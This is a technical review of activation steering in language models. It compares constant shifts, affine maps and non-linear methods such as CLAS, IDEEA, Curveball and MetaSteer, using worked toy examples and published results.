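Let g = (0, 1) be the unit vector for femaleness in the first invented example, so that g · h is 1 for man and king and 3 for woman and queen. Each of these operations turns king into queen, but they treat queen differently:

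| Operation | Formula | king (4, 1) becomes | queen (4, 3) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 | h + 2g | (4, 3) | (4, 5) |
| Set to 3 | h + (3 − g · h)g | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Swap | h + (4 − 2g · h)g | (4, 3) | (4, 1) |

Adding 2 to femaleness moves king from 1 to the target of 3, but it also moves queen from 3 to 5, which overshoots. Setting femaleness to 3 moves king by 2 and leaves queen where it is. Swapping reflects each word about a femaleness of 2, so king moves up to 3 and queen moves down to 1. When setting or swapping, the shift depends on the starting vector h, but both operations are still affine. If y is femaleness and x is the other coordinate, setting is (x, y) → (x, 3) and swapping is (x, y) → (x, 4 − y).

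If your only examples are man → woman and king → queen, you can't tell the three operations apart, because all three fit those examples perfectly. To distinguish them, you also need to know what should happen to words that are already female.

The formulas use g both to read femaleness and to change it. When reading and changing a concept require different vectors, as in the example with cat and happy, an affine intervention still works. If w is the vector for reading the concept, s is the vector for changing it and w · s = 1, then h + (k − w · h)s sets the concept to the value k.

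Setting the angle between an activation and a direction is not an affine operation. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes COAST, a method that sets the cosine between the activation and a direction r to a chosen value while keeping the activation's length. Suppose r is (0, 1) and the chosen cosine is 0.6. The points (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, and COAST moves both to (4, 3), the nearest point with that length and cosine. An affine map that did this would also have to send their midpoint, (3, 0), to (4, 3). But (3, 0) has length 3, so COAST sends it to (2.4, 1.8).

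*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) points out a practical advantage of affine maps. If a layer's last step is to multiply by a matrix O, you can replace O with WO and add b, so the intervention adds no computation when the model runs.

Gaintseva and colleagues also show what goes wrong with a swap. They wanted the image generator SDXL to draw motorcycles when asked for horses. A reflection did this, but it also turned motorcycles into horses. On prompts for motorcycles, a score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9. Their own map is also affine, but it works in one direction only, and it kept this score at 70.7. Leaving aside a rescaling step, it is

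h → h + x(m − n)

where n is the direction for horses, m is the direction for motorcycles and x is how much more horse-like the activation is than average. A motorcycle is about as horse-like as the average image, so it hardly moves.

Steering Llama 2 from toxicity to helpfulness gave a similar result. At the strongest setting, the one-way map cut a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the reflection formula gave 0.380 and badly damaged the model's output on unrelated topics. Both maps are affine, so the comparison doesn't show how a constant shift would have done.

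### Matching averages or matching spreads

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a constant shift is the best affine map for making the average of one group of activations equal the average of another while moving the first group as little as possible. For example, to give activations for toxic text the same average as those for non-toxic text, you add the non-toxic average minus the toxic average to each toxic-text activation. This is the usual recipe for a steering vector.

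If you also want the groups to have the same covariance, meaning the same spread in every direction, you generally need a matrix. With a single coordinate, the map is

h → μ′ + (σ′/σ)(h − μ)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group you start from, and μ′ and σ′ are those of the target group. For example, if male words have an average femaleness of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and female words have an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a word at 1.5 should move to 4. A constant shift would take it to 3.5. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) makes the same point, that subtracting averages implicitly assumes equal covariances.

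Singh and colleagues compared the two maps on short biographies. They moved the activations for men's biographies towards those for women's, then trained a classifier to predict each person's profession. With Llama 2, the gap between how often the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.143 to 0.139 with the constant shift and to 0.085 with the affine map. The affine map reduced accuracy only from 78.6% to 78.3%. The share of GPT-2's completions that were toxic fell from 25% to 16% with the shift and to 9% with the affine map, though the text became somewhat less fluent. In an experiment on dialects in tweets, the two maps worked about equally well.

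However, Singh and colleagues applied each map only to activations they had classified as male or toxic. This condition makes even the constant shift non-linear overall. For example, if a rule adds 2 to femaleness values below 2 and leaves other values unchanged, it turns 0 into 2 and 1 into 3. An affine map that did this would also turn 3 into 5, but the rule leaves 3 unchanged.

### Rotations and reflections between words

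A rotation advances every day of the week by one when no constant shift can. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, asked whether rotations could also represent the relations in the older analogy test. He took the average shift b for each relation, added it to 2,000 random word vectors, and found the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that came closest to reproducing the result. He did the same with an unrestricted matrix. These are some of the accuracies with GloVe vectors:

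| Relation | Constant shift | Rotation | Unrestricted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Country and currency | 26.7% | 30.0% | 46.7% |
| City and state | 92.6% | 52.9% | 89.7% |
| Plural verbs | 80.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 78.2% | 76.1% | 79.8% |

This doesn't mean that gender is a rotation. Ethayarajh fitted the matrices to imitate the constant shift, and he tested them on the same pairs he had used to compute it. The algebra also limits what the unrestricted matrix can do. Least squares gives

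h → h + (w · h)b

where w is the vector whose dot product with the random words is as close to 1 as possible. Every word therefore moves along b, as it does with the constant shift, and only the distance varies. The improvement on currencies comes entirely from changing how far each country moves.

Ethayarajh had good reason not to fit the matrices to the word pairs themselves, because there are far fewer pairs than dimensions. In *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020) did learn from pairs and tested on held-out pairs. They wanted one map to take king to queen and queen to king, and to leave words like "person" unchanged. A reflection does all of this if the unrelated words lie on the mirror.

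A single mirror works only if it passes through the midpoint of every pair, and real pairs are less regular than that. For example, "actress" is always female but "actor" is often neutral. Ishibashi and colleagues therefore also trained a network to choose a different mirror for each word, which makes the map non-linear. With GloVe vectors, they found:

| Map | Male–female | Capital–country | Unrelated words unchanged (male–female) |
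|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift, always added | 25.0% | 26.0% | 99.3% |
| Constant shift, added or subtracted as appropriate | 50.0% | 44.0% | not reported |
| One mirror | 12.5% | 26.0% | 100% |
| A mirror for each word | 45.8% | 76.0% | 99.7% |
| Unrestricted network | 4.2% | 18.0% | 5.1% |

The method in the second row had an advantage because its input included whether each word was male or female. Among the other methods, the word-dependent mirrors did best. But the unrestricted network, also non-linear, did worst, so the benefit came from combining non-linearity with a strong assumption about the form of the map. The male-female test used only 24 words. Its only affine alternative to a shift was a single reflection, and a more general affine map might have done better.

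### A change that no affine map can make

Let a be a concept and c a context, each either 0 or 1, and suppose you want to flip a only when c = 1. You might want to reverse a statement's truth value only on opposite day, for instance. If the activation is (a, c), the map f has to do this:

| Start | Target |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

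The starting points satisfy (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0). An affine map preserves this relation, because the constant b enters twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving a single b. So if an affine map gets the first three rows right, it must give

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = (1, 0) + (1, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1)

The target is (0, 1), so no affine map can make this change.

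You can also see this from the interaction term, which an affine map multiplies by W. The four starting points form a square, so their interaction term is zero and stays zero for any W, but the four targets have an interaction term of (−2, 0). Approximating doesn't help much, because the affine map with the smallest squared error gives a = 0.5 in all four cases.

The problem isn't simply that the change depends on context. These are the new values of a for three operations, each applied only when c = 1:

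| Operation when c = 1 | New value of a | Affine in a and c? |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | a + c | yes |
| Set to 1 | a + c − ac | no |
| Flip | a + c − 2ac | no |

A matrix can switch a shift on and off by making its size proportional to c. The changes made by set and flip depend on the current value of a, so making them depend on c too introduces the product ac, which is non-linear.

### When the activation already contains the product

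Now suppose that the activation has a third coordinate that holds ac. The flip becomes

(a, c, ac) → (a + c − 2ac, c, c − ac)

The last entry is the new value of a multiplied by c, which simplifies to c − ac because c² = c. All three entries are now linear functions of the old coordinates, so an affine map is enough. The four starting points are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which no longer lie in one plane, and an affine map can send four such points to any four points.

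Whether you need a non-linear intervention therefore depends on what the activation already contains. If a network computes the product between two layers, the same change needs a non-linear map at the earlier layer but only a matrix at the later one. The matrix has to update the product as well as a. If it changed only a, (1, 1, 1) would become (0, 1, 1), which never occurs naturally, and later layers that use the product would get the wrong value.

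The product also has to be large compared with any error in the coordinate that holds it. If the third coordinate holds 0.01ac, the matrix must multiply it by −200, so an error of 0.01 in that coordinate changes a by 2.

Truth and negation may be a real example of a product coordinate. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that activations for true and false affirmative statements separate along one direction, A, while those for negated statements separate along another, N. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied the same pattern in a small Qwen model by writing true and false versions of each fact in both affirmative and negated form. Both papers describe the pattern with a general truth direction, proportional to A + N, and a "polarity" direction, proportional to A − N. If A is the step from false to true in affirmative statements and N is the same step in negated ones, then A − N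 is the interaction term.

Here t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The coordinate along the general direction follows t, and the one along the polarity direction follows the product tp. Flipping the truth value of negated statements only replaces t with tp and tp with t. With suitable scaling, this swaps the two coordinates, which is a reflection. But *Truth is Universal* also reports statements, including comparisons between two numbers, whose true and false versions separate only along the general direction. Their activations lack the product, so the reflection wouldn't work.

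Language models may represent many such products. In 2024, Marks reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that linear probes could often read the "exclusive or" of two unrelated features, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present. This equals a + c − 2ac, so a probe that reads it perfectly must have access to the product or something equivalent. A commenter on the post tried a similar experiment on another model and got over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the combination. Another pointed out that a probe can get about 75% by reading whether either feature is present. That doesn't require the product, so 75% accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents it.

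Commenters also disagreed about why a model would represent products with no obvious use. It might compute many combinations in case one turns out to be useful. Or it might represent feature *a* slightly differently when feature *c* is present, for example because they compete for the same attention heads, which would produce a small interaction term by accident. In a toy network, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that a linear probe could read an exclusive or, but the probe's weights were about 2.4 times as large overall as those for a single feature. Larger weights imply a weaker signal, so an intervention that relied on it would be sensitive to noise.

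### Moving along a curve

On a curve, the correct direction for a small step is the tangent at the current point. If γ(z) is the point at position z, moving forward by α requires the shift

γ(z + α) − γ(z) ≈ αγ′(z)

where γ′(z) is the tangent. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use this as a steering rule. One learned function estimates z from the activation and another gives γ. If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = u + zv, the shift is αv from every starting point, which is ordinary steering.

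A constant shift works well locally if the tangent barely changes direction across the region where your activations start. If you take the shift from one point on a circle and use it at another point φ degrees away, the error is 2 sin(φ/2) times the shift's length, which is about 10% at 6 degrees, 50% at 29 degrees and 100% at 60 degrees. The step also has to be short, because a step of length α along the tangent ends about α²/(2R) outside a circle of radius R.

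A curved path doesn't always require a non-linear map, since a rotation can move points around a circle. But suppose a concept has four stages, at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), and one map must move each stage to the next. Since (2, 0) is twice (1, 0) minus (0, 0), an affine map that makes the first two moves must send (2, 0) to twice (2, 0) minus (1, 0), which is (3, 0). The fourth stage is at (2, 1), so no affine map can make all three moves.

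Paths like this seem likely when different features change at different stages, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Butt and colleagues used text-to-image models to generate images of five stages of each concept, such as hair from straight to coily, starting from the same random noise each time. The activations for the middle stages didn't lie on the line between those for the first and last. When they steered along that line, the images stayed near the first stage and then jumped to the last.

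Their curved paths produced smoother changes than a fixed direction did. In one model, a score for how well the change in the image matched the change in the text rose from 0.108 to 0.170. The curves were also better at reaching later stages that the researchers had left out when fitting them. However, the curves weren't compared with an affine map, which might have been enough.

### Fitting all three kinds of map

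You could settle this for a particular concept by fitting a constant shift, an affine map and a non-linear map to the same data. Collect pairs of activations, h before the change and h′ after it, from prompts that differ only in the concept. Include every starting value of the concept and several contexts. Then fit

- the average of h′ − h
- a matrix W and vector b that minimise the squared error of Wh + b
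- a small neural network that predicts h′ − h from h.

It makes sense to penalise the size of W − I, so that the affine map falls back to a constant shift when the data don't support a more complex map. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) makes a similar comparison for reading information, training a penalised linear probe and a non-linear probe on the same activations.

With equal numbers of each starting point and no noise, the invented examples would give these average squared errors:

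| Change | Constant shift | Affine map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to femaleness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set femaleness to 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap femaleness 1 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip a when c = 1, activation (a, c) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Flip a when c = 1, activation (a, c, ac) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In a real model, errors on the training pairs mean little. For activations with 4,096 entries, W has 16.8 million entries, and an affine map can usually fit up to 4,097 pairs exactly, even if you match the activations at random. A useful comparison of the maps therefore requires held-out pairs. Reducing the number of dimensions first also helps, as Singh and colleagues did when they cut Llama 2's activations to 768 dimensions. A non-linear map can overfit too, so if it does worse than the affine map on held-out pairs, it may just have had too little training data.

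A good test also holds out whole contexts. *Compressed Computation* describes a warning from Marks that if c is always 0 in the training data, a probe could learn either a or the exclusive or of a and c, because the two are equal in every example. They have opposite values when c is 1. A map fitted without that context has the same problem, and testing it on more pairs with c = 0 won't reveal it.

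A small error in the activation doesn't guarantee the right output, because later layers may be sensitive to the part the map gets wrong. The next step is to apply each map while the model runs and compare the result with inserting the real h′. If even h′ doesn't change the output as intended, you have probably chosen the wrong layer or position, and a better map won't help. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses this kind of control, and also tests steering vectors scaled to the size of the natural change between activations. You would also need to check unrelated outputs, since a map can change the concept but damage others.

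Any of the maps can also move an activation outside the region where the model's activations normally lie. A constant shift does this when it moves queen to a femaleness of 5, and a matrix with large entries can do it by amplifying noise. A neural network can be worse, because its training doesn't constrain its output far from the examples. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model between activations that represented distributions with averages from 300 to 700. Moving in a straight line pushed the predictions far from any distribution with the intended spread, while following the curve of the activations kept them much closer. A useful check is to compare each edited activation's distance from the nearest natural ones with the usual distance between natural activations.

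## How do context-dependent interventions work, and do they perform better?

Ordinary steering adds the same vector αv to every activation. Several methods published in 2026 let the strength, the direction or the layer depend on the input, while others move activations along a curve or retrain part of the model. In the published comparisons, these methods usually beat ordinary steering. But the gains vary a lot between tasks, and hardly anyone has tested whether an affine map would work as well as the non-linear methods.

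### Varying the strength

The simplest option is to steer only some inputs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, write this as

h → h + α · 1{x ∈ C} · v

where the middle factor is 1 if the prompt x meets a condition C and 0 if it doesn't. This avoids steering where it isn't wanted, but every activation that does move still moves by the same amount.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, calculate the strength from the activation itself. Their method, CLAS, is

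h → h + (c · h + c₀)d

Here d is a fixed steering vector of length 1, and training sets the vector c and the number c₀. The strength depends on context because h depends on the preceding text. At any one layer, though, this is still an affine map. Multiplying out gives

h → (I + dcᵀ)h + c₀d

where dcᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢcⱼ. So W is I + dcᵀ and b is c₀d. For the king-queen example, take d = (0, 1), c = (0, −1) and c₀ = 3. The strength is then 3 minus the word's femaleness, so king moves by 2 and queen stays where it is. This is the operation that sets femaleness to 3. If the direction also varied with h, the formula would multiply two quantities that depend on h, and the map would generally no longer be affine.

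To find d, Hsu and colleagues train a probe on about 200 labelled prompts per task. They then learn c and c₀ for every layer from ten examples of the desired output, using next-word prediction with the model's own weights frozen. The baseline uses the same directions with one strength for all layers, which they choose by trying a range of values and scoring the outputs. They also test two fine-tuning methods on the same ten examples. LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and ReFT trains a small change to its activations. The test prompts don't mention the desired behaviour. These are the average scores out of 100 on ten tasks:

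| Model | Constant shift | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 |

A further experiment shows most clearly why the strength might need to vary. The model receives a document and has to return a negative version, a positive version and an exact copy, all in a fixed format. With one sentiment direction, a constant strength pushes the whole output the same way, so it can't make one version more negative and the other more positive. CLAS did both in all four models and still copied the document almost perfectly. A map that is affine at each layer is therefore enough for this task.

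For the ten ordinary tasks, the reason for the gain is less clear. Hsu and colleagues also ran CLAS with random directions in place of the ones from the probes. The average scores across the four models, for seven of the tasks, are:

| Task | Constant shift | CLAS | CLAS with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| Step-by-step maths | 42.0 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
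| Translation | 43.3 | 65.0 | 73.5 |
| Truthful question answering | 58.5 | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Adding a short summary | 55.8 | 64.8 | 37.5 |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0 | 87.5 | 47.5 |
| Ornate vocabulary | 81.8 | 77.0 | 13.8 |

CLAS improves most on the first four tasks. The gain there seems to come from training coefficients at every layer on examples of the output, which lets the model learn the task along almost any direction. It can't come from adding the right amount of a concept, because a random direction works about as well as the right one on these tasks. For sentiment and vocabulary, the direction matters a great deal, but a constant strength works about as well as CLAS.

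### Varying the direction or the layer

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses several steering directions for the same concept and picks one for each input. For each attention head, the method records activations for examples with the target property, such as truthful answers, and for examples without it. A clustering algorithm divides each group into the same number of clusters, from two to six. The method then pairs each cluster from the second group with one from the first, and the vector between their centres becomes a steering direction.

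The method pairs each negative cluster with a positive one, choosing the pairing whose directions have the highest average cosine similarity. Suppose the negative clusters have centres at (0, 0) and (6, 0), and the positive ones at (1, 3) and (5, 3). One pairing gives the directions (1, 3) and (−1, 3), with a cosine of 0.8. The other gives (5, 3) and (−5, 3), with a cosine of −0.47, so the method keeps the first. If the clusters all contain the same number of points, the usual steering vector is (0, 3), which moves each negative centre to a point 1 unit away from its paired positive centre.

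When the model runs, one version of IDEEA finds the cluster centre nearest to the current activation and adds that cluster's direction. Another version picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, to preserve more of the activation's original meaning. Both versions intervene only in the heads where a linear probe detects the property best.

Wang and colleagues tested IDEEA on six models with two to nine billion parameters. Their main benchmark, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. They score each model by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by always replying "I don't know". On this measure, IDEEA beat the best method without input-dependent directions by 9.9% on average and by up to 23.5%. They also report gains for social behaviour, political leaning and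 toxicity.

Some of this advantage could come from a wider search. For the closest baseline, which steers the same heads with one direction each, the search covered nine combinations of strength and number of heads. For each version of IDEEA, it also covered five possible numbers of clusters, making 45 combinations.

The nearest-cluster rule isn't affine, because the direction jumps when an activation crosses from one cluster's region to another's. But an affine map could produce the same shifts at the cluster centres. In the example, adding (1 − x/3, 3), where x is the first coordinate, takes each negative centre to its partner. A head's activation in Llama 2 7B has 128 entries, so an affine map can generally match six different shifts at six centres. IDEEA's results therefore suggest that one direction per head is too few, but they don't show that the intervention has to be non-linear.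 One of the baselines, SEA, replaces the activation with a sum of two projections, so its shift also varies with the activation. But SEA doesn't fit its matrix to IDEEA's cluster pairs, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better affine map would do as well as IDEEA.

The steering layer can also vary with the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues steered chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 13 sets of two-answer questions and measured the effect with the slope measure introduced by Tan and colleagues. Choosing the best layer for each question, instead of one layer per set, increased the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. These figures are upper limits, because they picked each layer after seeing the results, and the best of 32 or 40 layers can't do worse than a fixed one. They then trained a small network to predict the best layer from the prompt, and report that using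 its predictions consistently works better than using a fixed layer, even on prompts unlike those in training.

### Moving in transformed coordinates

If activations lie on a curved surface, moving them in a straight line takes them off it. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by converting each activation to new coordinates, adding a constant there, and converting back.

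They get the coordinates from kernel PCA. Ordinary principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and describes each point by its position along them. Kernel PCA does the same after expanding each point into a longer list that includes products of its entries. For points with two entries, the expanded list could be

(1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂)

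The dot product of two such lists is (x · y + 1)², so you can calculate it without writing the lists out. This matters because an activation in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 entries, and its expanded list would have about 2.1 million. Raval and colleagues use squares or cubes in this formula and keep 20 coordinates. With φ(h) for the 20 coordinates of h, the method has four steps:

1. Average φ(h) over examples with the trait and over examples without it, subtract the second average from the first, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this vector z.
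2. For a new activation h, compute φ(h) + αz.
3. Convert the result back to an activation with an approximate inverse, ψ.
4. Add the residual h − ψ(φ(h)), which is the part of h that the 20 coordinates couldn't reproduce.

The inverse is only approximate because most points in the transformed space don't correspond to any activation. In the expanded list, for instance, the fourth entry must be half the square of the second, and adding a vector usually breaks this rule. To approximate the inverse for language models, Raval and colleagues use a regression that predicts activations from their coordinates. For synthetic data, they average the training activations, giving more weight to those with similar coordinates.

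Together, the steps give

h → h + ψ(φ(h) + αz) − ψ(φ(h))

Suppose φ squares the first entry of an activation and ignores the second, and we add 15 to the square. Starting from (7, 0.4), the transformed value goes from 49 to 64, and ψ returns (8, 0). Adding back the residual (0, 0.4) gives (8, 0.4). Starting from (1, 0.4), the transformed value goes from 1 to 16, and the result is (4, 0.4). Adding 15 to the transformed value therefore moves the first activation by 1 and the second by 3. If φ and ψ were both linear, every activation would move by the same vector.

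To test the effect of curvature, Raval and colleagues generated two groups of points on a sphere and placed them in a 512-dimensional space. They varied the curvature κ from 0.1 to 20 by setting the sphere's radius to 10/κ, and the steering strength from 0 to 20. Below a curvature of 2, Curveball and a constant shift performed about equally. Above 10, Curveball kept points about three times closer to the original data than the constant shift did. Across all settings, Curveball roughly matched or beat the constant shift at moving points close to the target group's centre in 72.9% of cases.

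The experiment favours Curveball in two ways. First, a constant shift of a given strength is 200 times larger relative to the size of the sphere at the highest curvature than at the lowest, so overshooting could explain part of the failure. Second, an inverse that averages training points can't return a point outside the region they span, which makes it easy to stay near the data.

The results on real models are mixed. The first four rows below show the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The last four show the increase in a score out of 100 that a language model gave to open-ended replies.

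| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, constant shift | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, constant shift | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that it is an AI | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Seeking power | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
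| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball beats linear steering in ten of the 16 comparisons but loses five, including humour and rudeness in Llama by wide margins, although Raval and colleagues say it consistently outperforms linear steering. The constant shift used in linear steering barely changed Phi's multiple-choice answers, but it strongly changed the model's tone. The strengths they tried may have been too low for the multiple-choice questions. The scores measure only how strongly a trait appears, not whether the text remained fluent.

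### Why a curved cloud doesn't imply a curved concept

Raval and colleagues justify their method by measuring how curved the activations are. They train networks to compress activations into a few coordinates and decode them. For pairs of points, they divide the length of the shortest path, measured through the decoder, by the straight-line distance between the compressed coordinates. The ratio is often well above 1, which they take as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

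But this ratio can be high without any curvature. If the decoder multiplies every coordinate by 3, every path becomes three times as long, so the ratio is 3 even though the space is flat.

Real curvature wouldn't settle the question either, because activations vary for many reasons that have nothing to do with the concept you want to steer. Suppose that a text's topic places its activation somewhere on a circle, and that politeness adds a third coordinate:

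(cos θ, sin θ, p), where p is 0 for rude texts and 1 for polite ones

The points form two circles, one above the other. The cloud is curved, since going halfway around a circle is 1.57 times as far as going straight across. Yet adding (0, 0, 1) turns every rude text's activation into exactly the right polite one. Conversely, the four corners of a square lie in a flat plane, but no affine map can flip one coordinate only when the other is 1.

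A concept needs more than a constant shift if the step from activations without it to activations with it depends on the starting point. Raval and colleagues tested something like this for Llama's willingness to accept correction. They grouped the activations without the trait into clusters and computed a steering vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall steering vector.

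This is better evidence, but unrelated variation between the paired examples could produce the same pattern. If the examples in a cluster happen to be extreme in some irrelevant way, their partners will usually be less extreme, so the steps will point partly towards the centre. An affine map can reproduce this shift, so differences like these don't by themselves show that Curveball is needed.

### Following a learned curve

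The curve-following rule that Butt and colleagues use for images has a similar form, with one coordinate instead of 20:

h → h + γ(e(h) + α) − γ(e(h))

Here e(h) is the activation's estimated position on the curve γ. On the earlier bent path through (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1), e would return 0, 1, 2 and 3. With α = 1, the shift would be (1, 0) at the first two points and (0, 1) at the third. If γ were straight, this would be ordinary steering.

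To learn both functions from their images of a concept's five stages, they take each pair of stages, with activations xᵢ and xⱼ, and minimise the squared length of

γ(e(xⱼ)) − γ(e(xᵢ)) − (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Using differences removes most of what the images share, such as layout and background. A second term penalises the model if the stages' coordinates are in the wrong order. The curve consists of a separate smooth function for each of the activation's 3,072 entries. Butt and colleagues fitted it to images from 800 initial noise patterns in FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models.

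They also report a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, which fell from 47.9 with a fixed direction to 28.6 with the curve (lower is better). A curve learned from the one-step version of the model also worked, without retraining, when the model took four steps and in another version of FLUX.1.

This baseline is fairer than many because it was trained on the same data as the curve, but the curve has about ten adjustable numbers per entry, compared with one for a fixed direction. The method is also easier to apply to images, since you can ask for "slightly wavy" hair and see whether you got it. The middle stages of truthfulness are harder to define.

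### Retraining the attention heads

In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) train small changes to the attention heads' matrices rather than adding anything directly to the activations. They replace each matrix W with W + ABᵀ, where A and B have few columns and therefore few parameters.

An attention head computes a vector q, the query, for the current position and a vector k, the key, for each position it can read from. A larger dot product q · k gives that position more weight. If the new matrices change these vectors by Δq and Δk, the dot product changes by

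q · Δk + Δq · k + Δq · Δk

Each term combines information from two positions, and a softmax turns the results into weights, so the same trained matrices can have a different effect in each text. No map that takes only the current activation as input can reproduce this in general, because the change also depends on the activations at other positions.

Jafari and colleagues train the matrices on pairs of responses, one of which expresses a requested concept better than the other. They combine many concepts in training and test the model on new ones. They use the same matrices for every concept, so the model has to learn to identify the requested concept from its input. MetaSteer is therefore closer to training a model to follow instructions about content and style than to building a steering vector.

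One of their tests is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. It asks a model to follow an instruction while working in a given concept, and it scores the concept, the instruction and the fluency of the text. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low. The best method previously reported on AxBench was simply to ask for the concept in the prompt, so Jafari and colleagues compare MetaSteer with that:

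| Model | Overall, prompting | Overall, MetaSteer | Instruction, prompting | Instruction, MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.05 | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.52 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.35 | 1.57 | 1.85 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.53 | 1.59 | 1.89 | 1.74 |

MetaSteer has the higher overall score every time, but in each family its lead is smaller for the larger model. In five of the six models, it follows the original instruction less well. The test concepts were new, but MetaSteer was trained on data from collections that Wu and colleagues had released, an advantage that prompting doesn't have. On a separate test of personality traits, MetaSteer and the best earlier method scored within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale.

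### How fair are the comparisons?

A method can beat a constant shift because the constant shift was badly tuned. Hsu and colleagues checked this by training constant strengths, one for each layer, on the same ten examples as CLAS. On Qwen, the trained strengths scored 54.3 across all 11 tasks, compared with 65.1 for the strength they had found by trial and 86.5 for CLAS. So CLAS's advantage doesn't come just from using training to set the strength. However, these baselines all steer at every layer, and a constant shift at one well-chosen layer might have done better.

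A gain could also come from having more parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS trains about 131,000 parameters, while a constant shift has only one, or 32 if each layer gets its own strength. The version of ReFT that Hsu and colleagues tested uses the same formula as CLAS but also trains the direction d, which roughly doubles the number of parameters. It still scored lower than CLAS in three of the four models, so the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation.

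But CLAS also used about 200 labelled prompts to set its direction, and LoRA and ReFT didn't use those prompts. When all three methods had 100 examples of the desired output instead of ten, LoRA came within about a point of CLAS on Qwen and Llama 70B and beat it on the two smaller Llama models.

Another advantage of a fixed direction is that you can use it as a probe. In Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS's directions detected their concepts with 95% average accuracy. ReFT's directions reached 69%, barely better than the 67% for random directions.

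Steering can also damage a model's other abilities. When Hsu and colleagues steered models towards step-by-step maths and tested them on all 11 tasks, CLAS did less damage than a constant shift in every model. But CLAS did more damage when they steered Llama 70B towards refusing toxic requests. Average accuracy fell by 30 points with CLAS and 8 with the constant shift, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 88 and 6 points respectively.

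There is little evidence from large models. The main exception is CLAS's test on a 70-billion-parameter model, where it gained 13 points over a constant shift. IDEEA's tests and MetaSteer's AxBench results cover models of up to nine billion parameters, and Curveball's tests cover models of up to about four billion. Curveball also adds computation when the model runs, because each new token requires comparisons with all the stored training activations.

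For many purposes, the most relevant comparison is with a plain instruction. Hsu and colleagues also ran the unsteered models with prompts that described the task. On Qwen2.5 7B, prompting averaged 86.8 over the same ten tasks, compared with 86.3 for CLAS without the description. On Llama 3.2 1B, prompting averaged 55.9 and CLAS averaged 58.3. Prompting did worst at getting Qwen to refuse toxic requests, where it scored 68 and CLAS scored 97.
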